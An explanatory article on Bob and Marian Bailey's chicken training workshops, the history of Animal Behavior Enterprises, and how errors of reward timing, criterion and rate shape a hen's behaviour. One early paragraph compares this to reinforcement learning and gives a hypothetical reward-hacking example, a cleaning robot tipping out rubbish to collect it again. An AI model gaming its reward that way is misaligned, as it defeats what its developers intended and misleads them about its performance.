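# Bob Bailey's chicken training workshops and fast feedback on reward errors

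## Operant conditioning and the company behind the workshops

Chicken training workshops are short courses in which people learn to train animals by training chickens. The American trainer Bob Bailey and his wife, the psychologist Marian Breland Bailey, began offering them to the general public in 1994. They taught methods that Marian and her first husband, Keller Breland, had developed at Animal Behavior Enterprises (ABE), a company that produced trained animals and animal shows. Most students work with dogs, horses or zoo animals, and few ever train a chicken again. Bailey wrote in *Yes, Chicken Workshops changed my life and can change yours* that trainers can test their skills on chickens without putting the behaviour of their own animals at risk.

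A chicken moves and learns quickly, so a badly timed or badly chosen reward soon shows in its behavior. Students at a workshop in August 2000 knew within several five-minute sessions that they had made a mistake, according to a participant's account published by CattleDog Publishing. This may interest AI readers because developers also train many AI systems with rewards, and a faulty reward can shape a system for a long time before anyone notices. The lesson may carry over only in part, however, because the workshops grew out of the animal-show business, and a hen and a computer program learn in different ways.

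### Rewarding a hen and rewarding a program

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of a behaviour make it more or less frequent. The psychologist B. F. Skinner set out the idea in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938). Bailey's lecture slides, *The Principles Of Operant Conditioning, or Animal Training* (2019), present it as a description, rather than a theory, of how humans and other animals learn to cope with their surroundings. A consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent is called a reinforcer, such as food for a hungry hen. If the food stops coming, the behaviour it maintained fades, which psychologists call extinction.

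Suppose a trainer wants a hen to peck a small black dot on a table. The hen might never do this unprompted, so the trainer starts by reinforcing something it already does. The University of Central Arkansas' *Keller Breland (1915–1965)* gives the steps for a pigeon, and they are the same for a hen. At first, any movement towards the dot earns food. Once the bird moves that way often, the trainer feeds only closer approaches, and finally only a peck on the dot itself. This procedure is called shaping. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* defines it as the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response. "Differential" means that some responses earn food and others do not. The criterion is the rule that determines which responses earn food at any given moment.

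Shaping requires an animal whose behavior varies slightly from moment to moment. When the trainer tightens the criterion, standing near the dot no longer earns a reward, so the hen tries other things, and the trainer reinforces those that are closer to a peck. According to the University of Central Arkansas' *Biography* of Marian Breland Bailey, she liked chickens partly because she thought they showed a lot of variability for reinforcement to select from.

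Food arrives late. In the second it takes to move a cup of grain to the hen, she may have lifted her head or turned away, and the food then follows that movement instead. Trainers deal with this by using a marker, usually a click or a whistle. They first pair the click with food until the hen has learned that food follows it. The click can then mark the exact movement that earned the food, even if the food comes a moment later. *Function matters*, a review of research on clicker training, describes the usual order as the target behaviour, the click immediately afterwards, and then the reinforcer.

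Bailey calls the marker a bridging stimulus. The Brelands coined the term in the mid-1940s, according to a 2005 paper by Bailey and the psychologist J. Arthur Gillaspy that Kraljevic quotes in *About Us*. In the early 1950s the Brelands tried a bridging stimulus on a pig that sometimes had to travel 40 or 50 feet to its food. Bailey recalled in *Animal Training*, a conference talk on the history of the method, that the pig performed much faster with a sound between the behaviour and the food, but he gave no measurements. In the same talk he warned trainers against treating the clicker as magic, since they still have to deliver the food well and the animal goes on learning after the click.

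Reinforcement learning in software takes its name from the same idea. A program tries actions, and a reward function chosen by its developers scores its behavior. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Reward specification means choosing a reward function that scores what the developers actually want. This is difficult because the training algorithm uses only the score. If the reward function for a cleaning robot counts pieces of rubbish collected, the robot may learn to tip rubbish out and collect it again. Researchers call it reward hacking when a program earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

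### From Skinner's pigeons to a farm in Minnesota

In Skinner's early experiments, he built and adjusted the equipment, and a machine delivered the food. As far as Peterson could establish in *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), Skinner first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943, while working on a wartime project to train pigeons to guide bombs, sponsored by the food company General Mills. On the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, Skinner and two graduate students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, shaped a pigeon to bowl. The bird learned to use its beak to swat a small wooden ball down a miniature alley into a set of pins.

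Marian traced the couple's decision to build a business on the method to a simpler demonstration from the same project. One of the pigeons was failing to peck its target, so Skinner took it out of the training box and shaped the response with a push button that worked the feeder, while the Brelands watched. Skinner credited the bowling pigeon instead. In a passage quoted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* page, he recalled that the sight of it so impressed Keller that he "gave up a promising career in psychology" to produce behaviour commercially.

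Shaping by hand let anyone with food, a signal and a good eye use the technique almost anywhere. It also made a person responsible for each reward. A feeder wired to a lever delivers food for every press and for nothing else, but a person can be late, misjudge what the animal did, or change the standard without noticing.

Sources give different dates for the start of ABE. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Marian Breland Bailey (1920–2001)*, the Brelands left the University of Minnesota and started the company in 1943, on a farm at Mound, Minnesota. The University of Central Arkansas biography of Marian gives the date as 1947. The two dates probably mark different events. According to Bailey's slides *Brief Operant Conditioning*, the couple trained animals outside Skinner's laboratory from 1943, while the company papers listed in the University of Central Arkansas' *ABE Documents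 By Decade* include a first contract with General Mills dated 17 September 1947. Time's *Science* report on the couple also describes Keller as personnel manager of a firm outside Minneapolis in 1947.

### What ABE sold and how it worked

The Brelands began with dogs. They expected thousands of owners to come, but established dog trainers dismissed the method, and the couple turned to farm animals and advertising. For the feed division of General Mills, they created a travelling show in which chickens danced, played the piano and found hidden objects. A feed salesman ran the show at local stores and rewarded the birds. The company moved to Hot Springs, Arkansas, in 1951 and opened the IQ Zoo there in 1955, where chickens walked tightropes and rabbits rode toy fire trucks. It also built coin-operated booths in which an animal performed with no trainer present, developed dolphin and whale shows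 for marine parks, and did research for the US government. In one government project, it trained ravens to take photographs with small cameras held in their beaks.

Much of this work depended on animals performing for strangers, or for a machine, far from their trainers, so sloppy training would fail in front of a paying customer. Bailey's slides list the company's objectives as accurate behaviour, trained quickly and efficiently, at the least cost. The Brelands also saw their business as a test of the science. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), their paper on trained behaviours that broke down, they described the aim as "the engineering control of animal behavior".

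Bailey says that ABE trained more than 140 species and had trained more than 15,000 animals by 1984, when he stopped counting. The University of Central Arkansas says the company trained 150 species and had over 40 staff at its height. At its busiest, the company had about 1,000 animals in training at once. These figures come mostly from the company's own people or writers close to them, and nobody appears to have audited them, but they agree fairly well with one another.

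Few of the trainers had any scientific education. Bailey remembers them as "Arkansas farm boys", hardly any of them college graduates. Recruits had to look after the company's animals for at least a year before they could train one under supervision. Experienced trainers handled as many as 12 chickens at a time. Trainers had to follow the company's procedures and keep records of their sessions, which let them compare this week's method with last week's more reliably than they could from memory. Bailey summarized what they learned as "You get what you reinforce, not what you want."

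ABE also applied reinforcement to its own staff. It paid trainers cash bonuses for finding faster or more accurate ways to train, and spent between 10 and 20 per cent of its gross income on developing new methods. Bailey gives the example of the dancing chicken, one of ABE's standard acts. He says that over ten years, research halved the time needed to train one, even though the Brelands had been good at it from the start. He does not say how many hours the training took before or after, or which changes made the difference. Some of the gain may have come from practice. Still, ABE trained the same act repeatedly and recorded each session, so it was well placed to notice an improvement of that size.

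### From feed salesmen to the public

The workshops grew out of classes ABE taught its clients. The first students were General Mills feed salesmen, who needed to keep the show animals performing on the road. Bailey dates that first class to 1948. Mary Hunter, in *To change the behavior of the trainer, try training a chicken!*, dates it to 1947 and says there were six salesmen. Either date fits a contract signed in September 1947. By 1950, Bailey writes, graduates of these classes had taken trained animals across the United States and given tens of thousands of performances.

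Bailey learned the method as a student of the Brelands. In 1962 he was director of training for the US Navy's new marine mammal programme at Point Mugu, California. He had a degree in biology and several years' experience of studying and modifying animal behaviour, and he thought this had prepared him for the job. The Navy had hired the Brelands as consultants, and they taught a class of six, including Bailey, for four to six hours a day, five days a week. Each day cycled through lecture, discussion and practice. As the course went on, the lectures got shorter and practice came to take up the most time.

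To the students' surprise, the animals in the practice periods were barnyard chickens. The tasks were simple, such as telling one target from another, but the students had to train them precisely and fast, often with distractions meant to disturb bird and trainer. Bailey says it took him months to see why the Brelands had chosen chickens. He later found that all of ABE's own staff had also learned on chickens, and had been taught to blame training failures on the trainer, never the animal. In his account, the skills transferred at once to dolphins, dogs or any other species, with some adjustment. Bailey, who went on to teach the course for decades, reports no comparison with trainers who had learned some other way.

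Keller Breland invited Bailey to join ABE in 1965, shortly before dying of heart disease. Bailey began running the company in 1969 and married Marian in 1976. They closed the business in 1990. Until then, the chicken classes had been open mainly to corporate clients and government agencies. From 1994, the Baileys offered the classes to the public, driving around the country with a trailer full of birds. Pat Miller's *Training Other Species to Become a Better Dog Trainer*, in Whole Dog Journal, describes a two-day class in Monterey, California, in the late 1990s, with 22 dog trainers and 16 chickens.

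It is unclear whether the Baileys were the first to teach the public this way. Terry Ryan, a dog trainer in Washington State, ran camps in the late 1980s at which students trained rats, and she says her chicken training evolved from those sessions. She says a new version, with more emphasis on mechanical skill and on the science, began in 1994, but she doesn't say when she first taught a class with chickens. Modern Farmer's *If You Can Train a Chicken, You Can Train Anything* credits the Baileys with the idea and says they worked with Ryan to organise camps. If they did work together, the two accounts of 1994 may partly describe the same events.

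Marian died of pneumonia in September 2001, while she and Bob were preparing another workshop. He resumed teaching the following summer. For several years he gave public workshops only in Sweden. He returned to the United States in 2013 with a fellow trainer, Parvene Farhoody, and retired from full-time teaching in 2016. Kirsten Kraljevic, who had taken all five of his workshops in 2002, later built a small training facility in Mobile, Alabama. My Chicken Workshops' *2026 Workshop Schedule* lists classes there in 2025 and 2026, at $2,000 for a standard five-day course. It also lists Bailey as co-teacher of a December 2025 class for police dog handlers.

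## How the workshops run and why they use chickens

### Five courses and two birds

Bailey's full programme had five courses, and Kraljevic still teaches the sequence in Mobile. The My Chicken Workshops schedule lists them as discrimination, cueing, criteria, chaining and teaching. Students must take them in that order, although the instructor may let someone take criteria before cueing. Each course lasts 40 hours over five consecutive days, split between lectures and work with Leghorn chickens.

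Discrimination means responding to one stimulus and not to another, as when a hen pecks a red disc and ignores a blue one. In the cueing course, students teach a bird to act only on a signal. One exercise is the "go out", in which the hen waits at one end of a table until the student shows her a red reflector, then goes to touch a target at the other end. The criteria course has a harder exercise, in which students train two birds to walk around two coloured cones in different ways, and to change route if a cone changes colour mid-walk. Chaining joins several behaviours into a sequence. In the Baileys' two-day class in Monterey, the chain had only two parts. The hen stretched a rubber band and then pecked a target, and she got her click and food only after doing both.

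Each student has two chickens and a partner. One student trains while the other watches, criticises and sometimes records results, then they change places. According to My Chicken Workshops' *Frequently Asked Questions*, many students learn at least as much from watching as from training. Students occasionally swap birds and may find that what worked with one hen fails with the next. The instructors give exact procedures for some problems, but later in the week they may offer only hints. They also evaluate the students. Laurie Higgins, who took the discrimination and cueing courses with Bailey and Farhoody in 2013, told Mary Hunter that stress was probably her biggest difficulty, but that the pressure was off once she had failed her first evaluation.

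### Clicking, feeding and stopping

In Monterey, the Baileys first taught students to pick up a chicken quickly, hold its wings against its body and carry it under one arm. They taught feeding next. The clicker is fixed to the handle of a measuring cup, so the trainer can click and offer food with the same hand. In *How to see a chicken peck* (2010), a student with low vision who attended two of the Baileys' camps in 1999 recalls that each click earned the bird one peck from the cup.

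Clicking and feeding correctly is harder than it sounds. A dog trainer who described a chicken camp for the American Kennel Club was at first so slow to move the cup away that the hen took several pellets. When the trainer hurried, the hen got nothing. Bailey also warned the Monterey students against clicking in a rhythm, because the bird would learn the rhythm instead of the behaviour. Some still did it despite reminders from Bailey and their partners, according to Whole Dog Journal. At one of Terry Ryan's camps, students practised clicking and feeding on each other before they worked with the birds, as a participant wrote for Karen Pryor Clicker Training.

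Training sessions are short. *Seven Things a Behavior Analyst Learned from a Chicken* (Barbera, 2013) describes bursts of 30 to 60 seconds at another of Ryan's camps. After each burst, the student picked up the hen, and the instructors worked out what had gone right or wrong and planned the next one. A mistake could therefore continue for only about a minute before somebody looked for it. After about ten minutes of these bursts and reviews, the bird went back to her cage for a drink and a rest.

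Premier K9 Club's *chicken camp day 3* (2010) describes a discrimination exercise, also from one of Ryan's camps. The student first reinforced pecks at a circle, then at a hexagon of the same colour. The student then added a triangle and gave no food for pecking it. If the hen pecked the triangle, the student took the hexagon away and let her keep pecking without food. Her pecking often increased for a while, which is called an extinction burst, and afterwards the student put the hexagon back. The student moved the shapes around the table throughout, presumably so that the hen would learn the shape and not its position. Someone had to count the hen's responses, because Ryan's students were to raise the criterion once she was right 80 per cent of the time.

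Bailey's rule for organising training is "Think! Plan! Do!" In the slides for a 2019 course, *Dr. Bob Bailey in Copenhagen*, he tells trainers to keep the three stages apart. The thinking stage is for new ideas. In the planning stage, trainers define and simplify the behaviour, and mistakes still do little harm. Once the session starts, they only carry out the plan. A trainer who stops to consider whether a glancing peck deserves a click has probably missed the moment to click. Bailey therefore wants trainers to decide beforehand what they will and will not reinforce, and to define any new behaviour in one sentence. If they cannot, he says, they should stop training.

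He also limits how long a trainer persists with a bad plan. A carefully considered plan that fails once is worth another try. After two failures in a row, the trainer stops, reassesses, and either tries again or goes back to thinking. After three, according to the slides, the trainer "bangs head three times on nearest wall". The rule works only if the trainer recognises a failure, which is one reason to work with a partner and keep written records.

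### The advanced course of August 2000

The veterinarian Sophia Yin was one of nine trainers in the advanced course the Baileys taught in August 2000. CattleDog Publishing has reprinted her account, which first appeared in the magazine Bark. The trainers had five days to teach each of two chickens a different task.

The first bird had to climb a ladder to a platform one foot wide, turn around and cross a narrow bridge to a second platform. There she pecked a tethered ping-pong ball so that it swung around its post. She turned around again, went down another ladder, and knocked over a yellow bowling pin and then a blue one, regardless of how the trainer had arranged them. The second bird had to take hold of a loop tied to a bread pan and drag the pan two feet in one continuous pull. In a separate exercise, she had to peck a black dot one centimetre wide three times in 15 seconds, but only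 when cued with a red laser dot.

Each bird trained for 60 to 90 minutes a day, or between five and seven and a half hours over the whole course. If every session lasted five minutes, that makes 12 to 18 sessions a day. After each session the trainers wrote down how often they had reinforced the correct behaviour, how often they had reinforced a wrong one, and what percentage of the time the bird had offered the correct one. They used these figures to decide when to expect more of the bird and to see when they had made mistakes.

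Some mistakes were obvious from the hen's behavior. If the click was a fraction of a second off, she might peck the red cue dot instead of the black target, shake the loop instead of pulling it, or grasp the ball instead of pecking it. Inconsistency was harder to see, because a trainer who accepted a slightly different peck each time might notice only that the hen was learning slowly. The trainers therefore used their notes to check whether their criteria had shifted between trials. Yin says they needed several sessions to notice a mistake, but they ran 12 to 18 sessions a day, so they could usually notice it the same day.

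Yin writes that by the fifth day the birds were performing on cue "like pros". She gives no success rates or session counts, so readers can't tell from her account how large an error had to be before the trainers caught it, or how many errors they missed.

Another student took much longer to find a mistake. Sarah Richardson, who attended three weeks of the Baileys' courses in Hot Springs the same year, described it in a column for Fox 26 Medford, an Oregon television station. She had taught her chicken to walk up a plank to a platform. After each success she fed the bird, picked her up and put her back at the bottom to practise again. Over the week the chicken walked more and more slowly, and finally refused the last few steps. Richardson was giving plenty of food and could not explain the change. After watching them, Bailey said the chicken disliked the way Richardson picked her up, so reaching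 the platform brought a punishment as well as food. Richardson could tell from the bird's behaviour that something was wrong, but she needed a more experienced trainer to see what it was. She does not say whether the chicken recovered when the handling changed, which would have tested Bailey's explanation.

### Why chickens

The workshops use chickens mainly because they are fast. A hen moves quickly and repeats a behaviour many times in a few minutes, which gives a reward error more chances to take hold and the student more chances to correct it. Monique Feyrecilde, another trainer quoted by Fox 26 Medford, says chickens "acquire and abandon behaviors quickly". Higgins similarly found that she could fairly quickly correct a bird that had gone wrong, provided she changed her own behaviour.

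Hens also leave when the food comes too slowly. In both Yin's class and the Monterey class, they went down to the floor to look for food. A dog may stay and keep trying. The trainer who wrote for the AKC argues that dogs put up with unclear signals, and that an eager dog makes the trainer's mistakes hard to notice. According to *How to see a chicken peck*, a dog also responds to a cross look, whereas a chicken that is not earning food wanders off. An owner's bond with a dog can thus hide a low rate of reinforcement. It can also make a failure feel personal, which seldom happens when students train a borrowed hen.

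According to Kraljevic's workshop, chickens also play and investigate less than "higher animals", so students spend less time waiting for a bird to finish something irrelevant. The trainers base these judgements on experience and give no measured comparison between species. Bailey says the Brelands looked for a better teaching animal and always came back to the chicken, but he does not say which animals they tried.

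Some advantages of using chickens are practical. *Chickens Are a Lot Smarter than I Originally Thought* (Hazel, O'Dwyer and Ryan, 2015) explains why the University of Adelaide chose them for a class of more than 100 students. The university had tried horses in 2007, but there were too few, and some students could not handle them safely. Dogs were easier to handle, but few owners would let novices train their pets. Students also leave the chickens behind at the end of the week, so they don't have to live with any bad habits they have taught the birds.

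However, the next student may inherit those habits. The Premier K9 Club trainer was sure that someone had rewarded one hen for pecking a heart shape, and expected to have to undo that training. Fear also affects how a bird performs. Before a one-day class for behaviour analysis students, the psychologist Cody Morris spent about two months getting eight chickens used to handling, strangers and the clicker. Even then, timid birds needed more practice than bold ones, according to Salve Regina University's *Behavior analysis graduate students learn to train chickens*. Slow progress in a workshop may reflect the bird's history or temperament as well as the student's technique.

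The workshops nevertheless keep ABE's rule of looking for the fault in the trainer first. Bailey writes in his slides that if an animal does not appear to learn, "most likely the trainer is doing something wrong". The trainer may have failed to define the behaviour, to make it worthwhile, or to control what else is competing for the animal's attention. Barbera learned a stricter version at Ryan's camp, that the learner is never wrong, although she also learned that a hen may stop working because she is tired, full or about to lay an egg. As a working rule, it directs students to the things they can change. Yin writes that the trainers in her class would once have blamed a "dim-witted chicken" for slow learning, but now checked their own timing, consistency and rate of reinforcement.

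### Does the skill transfer to other animals?

*Welcome to Kirsten’s Chicken Workshops*, addressed to prospective students of My Chicken Workshops, repeats Bailey's claim that the skill transfers at once to other species. Many former students agree. Donna Wilson Wolff, who already had years of training experience, spent three weeks with Bailey and Farhoody and says she saw an improvement as soon as she went home to her dogs. Higgins began teaching the "go out" exercise to her horse Atticus, and Hunter reported that they were doing well. Higgins also noted that chickens will chase a food cup but horses are not used to chasing their food, a difference trainers have to allow for. *How to see a chicken peck* credits the camps with improvements in dog training, public speaking and work with a boy who spoke only three words.

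These accounts seem sincere, but they are weak evidence. They come mostly from people who chose to pay for a course and were glad they had. The Fox 26 Medford column collected answers from the writer's Facebook friends, and its introduction mentions Ryan's online camps. None of these trainers reports measuring their skill before and after the course.

Hazel and colleagues surveyed students before and after a two-hour class in Adelaide, which they modelled on one of Ryan's workshops. The share who felt confident in their ability to train animals rose from 51.5 to 67 per cent, and the share who said they knew a lot about it rose from 6.9 to 19.1 per cent. But the study had no comparison group, and many students had attended other lectures on learning and behaviour between the two surveys. It also measured only opinions and didn't test whether the students had become better at training a chicken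 or a dog. Ryan, one of the study's three authors, sells chicken workshops.

There appears to be no controlled study of trainers taught with chickens. The closest is *Why workshops work* (2023), a German experiment by Meier, Theby and colleagues, who thank Bailey for his help with the design. They believed it was the first study to compare ways of educating animal trainers. They randomly assigned volunteers to either a two-day workshop or a book on reinforcement training. Each volunteer then had two weeks to teach a goat to stand on a platform, rest its chin on the trainer's hand and let a second person touch its neck, as if for a blood sample. Two observers graded the results from video without knowing who had attended the workshop.

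The 15 people from the workshop did better than the 15 with the book. A difference that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred if the two methods worked equally well. The workshop group also needed less time, an average of 103 minutes compared with 148 for the book group, though an expert trained a goat in 34 minutes. Only three people, all from the workshop, achieved the whole behaviour.

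This is fairly good evidence that a course with an experienced teacher can beat a book, but much weaker evidence about transfer. The workshop group had practised on sheep, concentrating on the same chin rest they later taught the goats. They also had about nine hours of theory, so the practice with animals may not explain the result. Meier and colleagues did not score the timing or frequency of rewards, the skills chicken workshops are meant to improve. To test Bailey's claim, researchers would need to give two groups the same teaching, one with chickens and the other with dogs, then compare their clicks and results on a species new to both.

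## What errors of timing, criterion and rate teach the bird

A trainer feeding a hen has to decide when to reward her, what to reward and how often, which Bailey calls timing, criteria and rate in *Practices Of Operant Conditioning, or Animal Training*. In an interview with Sophia Yin on the CattleDog Publishing site, he ranked late or badly timed rewards first among the errors he saw most often in the workshops, followed by inconsistent criteria and stinginess with food. He added that trainers often fail to control the surroundings, so the animal becomes distracted or afraid. Bailey says imprecise timing of both the click and the food was also the most common error at ABE. He gives no counts for either claim.

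His maxim "You get what you reinforce, not what you want" applies to all of these errors. The hen doesn't know what the trainer intended, so whatever she was doing when the click came tends to become more frequent.

### Timing

Suppose a hen pecks the black dot and then turns towards the red laser light that serves as her cue. A click at the moment of the peck reinforces the peck, but a click half a second later reinforces turning to the light. After a few late clicks, she may peck the light itself. To the trainer, who meant to reward the peck, she seems to have confused the target with the cue. Birds in Yin's class made this mistake when the click was slightly off, though Yin does not describe the sequence in detail.

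The food can also reinforce the wrong behaviour after a well-timed click. Bailey shows students a diagram in which the animal does several other things in the five seconds between the target behaviour and the food, and asks which of them the food reinforces. In his view, the effect on each behaviour depends on when and where the food arrives, how often the animal has earned food for that behaviour before, and what kind of response it is.

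Trainers can correct a bird's aim by choosing where they offer food, a principle Bailey phrases as "Click for behavior, feed for position." Stale Cheerios' *To change the behavior of the trainer* gives the example of a chicken that pecks to the right of the target's centre. The trainer clicks for the peck but offers the food to the left, so the bird has to move back across the target. Eventually she "splits the difference" and pecks nearer the middle.

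A trainer who waits to see the peck before pressing the clicker will click after it. Bailey therefore tells trainers to know the animal, anticipate its response and use video to check their timing. If the moment has passed, he would rather they gave nothing, and he credits the motto "Better never than late!" to a student, Devon Gaston.

### Criterion

A trainer who has been rewarding a hen for pecks anywhere near a dot may suddenly reward only pecks at the centre. If the hen rarely hits it, she gets almost no food, and the trained pecks near the dot begin to fade. She makes repeated mistakes, then loses interest. According to a list of lessons from a chicken camp published by TAGteach (2013), repeated errors are a sign that the task is too hard, the reinforcement too low, or both. The trainer can return to a standard the hen often meets, then tighten it in smaller steps.

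A criterion that is too low is harder to notice, because the hen stays busy and eats well. She learns that a glancing peck is good enough, or that food comes whatever she does. Bailey warns that sloppy operant conditioning is easy and still teaches behaviour, so some trainers come to believe that a sloppy result is the best they can get. He tells trainers to reinforce one criterion at a time. If a trainer starts demanding pecks that are both harder and better centred, a hen that earns nothing for a hard but off-centre peck may stop pecking hard.

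Trainers can also keep an easy criterion for too long. Bailey advises them not to strengthen intermediate behaviour unnecessarily. He also teaches the psychologist Nevin's idea of behavioural momentum, which suggests why intermediate behaviour can be hard to replace. Each reinforcement adds "mass" to a behaviour, and a behaviour with more mass takes more unrewarded attempts to eliminate. A hen that has earned food fifty times for standing beside the dot will probably be slower to stop doing so than one that has earned it five times.

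Trainers sometimes apply criteria inconsistently because they make poor decisions in the moment. In other cases, Bailey told Yin, they know what the final behaviour should look like but have not analysed the steps towards it, so they fail to recognise a good attempt. If Yin's class rewarded a wrong behaviour a few times in a row, she writes in her account for CattleDog Publishing, they were "back to square one".

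### Rate of reinforcement

A hen on a low rate of reinforcement is easily distracted and may leave to look for food, as hens did in the Baileys' classes. If the session notes show few correct responses, the criterion was probably too high. If she made many correct responses but the trainer was slow to feed her, the trainer needs to click and deliver food faster. Bailey warns against simply feeding the animal more. Food given to keep a hen on the table reinforces whatever she is doing there, so the trainer raises the rate by lowering the criterion.

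### The matching law

Bailey considers it worse to reward a bad response than to miss a good one, and he bases this on a laboratory finding called the matching law. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein found that pigeons with two sources of food divided their pecks in proportion to the food they had obtained from each. Researchers later found similar behaviour in flies, mice, rats, monkeys and humans, according to *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*. For two alternatives, the law is

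B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2)

where B1 and B2 are the rates of the two behaviours, and R1 and R2 are the rates of reinforcement the animal obtains from them.

Suppose one trainer clicks 20 times for pecks at the right dot and 5 times, by mistake, for pecks at the wrong one. The right dot has earned 20 of 25 rewards, so the law predicts that the hen will direct 80 per cent of her pecks to it and 20 per cent to the wrong dot. A second trainer fails to click for 5 of the same 20 correct pecks but never clicks for the wrong dot. The right dot has now earned all 15 rewards, and the law predicts no wrong pecks. Each trainer made five errors, but only the first taught the hen to peck the wrong dot. To reduce the wrong dot's predicted share to 5 per cent, the first trainer would need to have clicked 95 times in total for the right one.

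The comparison leaves out what happens when a trainer misses too many good responses. With one click for the right dot and none for the wrong one, the formula still gives a perfect score, although a real hen would probably have left the table to search the floor. If we add searching the floor as another alternative, worth as much to her as five clicks, then 15 clicks on the table should keep 75 per cent of her behaviour there, and five clicks only half. A trainer can therefore miss some good pecks, but only while the overall rate of clicks stays high enough to keep the hen working.

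However, the matching law comes from conditions unlike those of a workshop. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation* notes that animals match consistently in tasks where each option makes a reward available after a varying interval and holds it until the animal collects it. Checking the poorer option occasionally makes sense in those tasks because food may be waiting there, whereas a hen in a workshop has no reward waiting at the wrong dot.

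Researchers also usually measure matching after behaviour has settled. In *A Free-Operant Reward-Tracking Paradigm to Study Neural Mechanisms and Neurochemical Modulation*, the researchers kept rats on each ratio of rewards for three days and analysed only the third. The rats still deviated systematically from the simple law. In shaping, by contrast, the trainer may change the criterion several times in an hour.

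A more general version of the equation allows for animals that respond less sharply to differences in reward. According to *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*, the ratio of behaviours typically follows the ratio of rewards raised to a power of about 0.8. With 20 right clicks, 5 wrong ones and no other bias, this predicts about 75 per cent of pecks to the right dot instead of 80, so the wrong clicks do slightly more harm.

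Using the law to forecast a hen's errors raises a further problem. If an animal's choices match its rewards, each option it uses must be rewarded equally often per attempt. But a trainer who clicks for every right peck and one wrong peck in five rewards the right dot five times as often per peck. The hen could then satisfy the law only by pecking one dot exclusively, and she would probably settle on the right one. This fits Bailey's qualification that a trainer who ignores the law can still teach the behaviour, though less efficiently and less accurately. The 80/20 split is best read as a guide to which kind of error is worse, not as a prediction of how many wrong pecks a particular hen will make.

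Bailey also says ABE's data "demonstrated clearly" that rewarding unwanted behaviour was worse than failing to reward wanted behaviour. In his conference talk, he says the company recognised the matching law before anyone had named it. He cites no figures or publication, and nobody appears to have published the data. The data may no longer exist, since Yin says most of ABE's records burned in a fire.

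Experiments with people offer some independent support. *Parametric evaluation of procedural fidelity level with combined errors during differential reinforcement* (O'Neill, Rey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by St. Peter Pipkin and colleagues in which students earned points by clicking one of two buttons on a screen. The program was supposed to reward only one button, but the researchers deliberately introduced errors. When the program only withheld points the students had earned, they seldom clicked the wrong button, even at the highest error rate. When it rewarded the wrong button, whether or not it also withheld earned points, the students came to prefer that button if the program followed the rule 40 per cent of the time or less. At 60 per cent or more, they still preferred the right one.

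A later study by Hronek and Kestner, in which people earned points for not clicking, also found that rewarding the wrong response harmed performance more than withholding an earned reward. But withholding rewards did harm some participants' performance when the program followed the rule 60 per cent of the time. These results support the direction of Bailey's advice, but also suggest that learners can tolerate a fair number of bad rewards, at least in simple tasks with a fixed rule. None of the experiments involved shaping a new behaviour.

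### When a late reward still works

One of Bailey's own examples shows that a chicken can learn even when rewards come late. He taught a blind newspaper reporter to train a chicken to peck a ping-pong ball very hard. The reporter first learned to recognise the sound of a peck on the correct target, then worked by sound alone, so every reward came late. Bailey concludes that delayed reinforcement may still work if the delay is consistent. Presumably the chicken learned because the peck came before every reward, while its other movements varied. Bailey gives neither the length of the delay nor the number of sessions, so the example doesn't show how much the delay slowed the training.

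The clicker also has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. In *The click is not the trick*, Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments with shelter puppies aged 8 to 22 weeks. They randomly assigned the puppies to receive food alone, food after the spoken sound "chee", or food after a click. The same person trained every puppy, and puppies in the two signal groups first heard their signal paired with food 20 times.

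In the first experiment, 89 puppies learned to sit for longer and longer periods. The required time rose by three seconds after three successes in a row and fell by three seconds after two failures. Puppies that got food alone learned to sit significantly longer than those that heard "chee". The clicker group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

The second experiment tested whether a click helps when the trainer is too far away to deliver food immediately. Seventy-five puppies learned to touch a cone with their noses while the trainer moved back in steps, up to nearly six metres. In the third, 90 puppies had to touch particular blocks in a row of five, with fewer blocks earning food as the puppies advanced. The groups did not differ significantly in either experiment.

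The experiments could detect only medium or large effects, so they may have missed a small advantage from the clicker. They also did not compare accurate clicks with late ones, which would have tested Bailey's emphasis on timing directly. The puppies without a marker waited an average of about three seconds for food in the first two experiments and 1.2 seconds in the third, and many learned the tasks anyway. This is good evidence that a dog can learn a sit or a nose touch without a precise marker, but it is weaker evidence about a hen that must peck a dot one centimetre wide and ignore a light beside it.

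*What's in a Click?* (Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues, 2020) combined six studies and found a medium effect for training with clicks and similar signals. The studies compared trained behaviour with a baseline before any training, so the effect shows that animals learn from the whole procedure, food included. It doesn't show how much the click adds, and so doesn't contradict the previous result.

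The Baileys did not think every task needed a clicker. Marian told Yin that trainers who don't know exactly what they want would do better to "just chuck food". She valued the clicker for picking out a delicate point in a behaviour, provided the trainer's timing was good.

### Instinctive drift

A better trainer could have avoided all the errors described so far. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) described failures of another kind, in which animals replaced a behaviour that earned food with one that did not.

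In one case, pigs carried large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", usually four or five coins for each reward. At first a pig would work quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months it began to drop each coin on the way, root at it, toss it in the air and drop it again. The Brelands thought the pig might not be hungry enough, but the behaviour grew stronger when they made it hungrier. Eventually a pig took about 10 minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not earn enough food in a day. This happened with one pig after another.

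A raccoon had similar trouble with coins. It easily learned to pick up a single coin, but was reluctant to drop it in the box. When it had to deposit two coins for each reward, it spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it earned no reward, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

Chickens failed in this way too. In one exhibit, a hen pulled a loop to release a plastic capsule containing a toy. The capsule rolled down a slide and stopped near the end, and the hen pecked it off the slide to the customer. Most hens learned this quickly, but at least 20 per cent began to drag capsules back into the cage and pound them on the floor, which earned no food. Some did this with more than half of their capsules. The problem almost always began only after the capsules started to roll towards the birds.

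In another exhibit, a hen pulled a loop to swing a small baseball bat and ran to a feeder after a good hit. When the Brelands removed the cage for photographs, hens that had performed well chased the ball all over the field. The hens had never had access to the ball, and nobody had rewarded them for chasing it.

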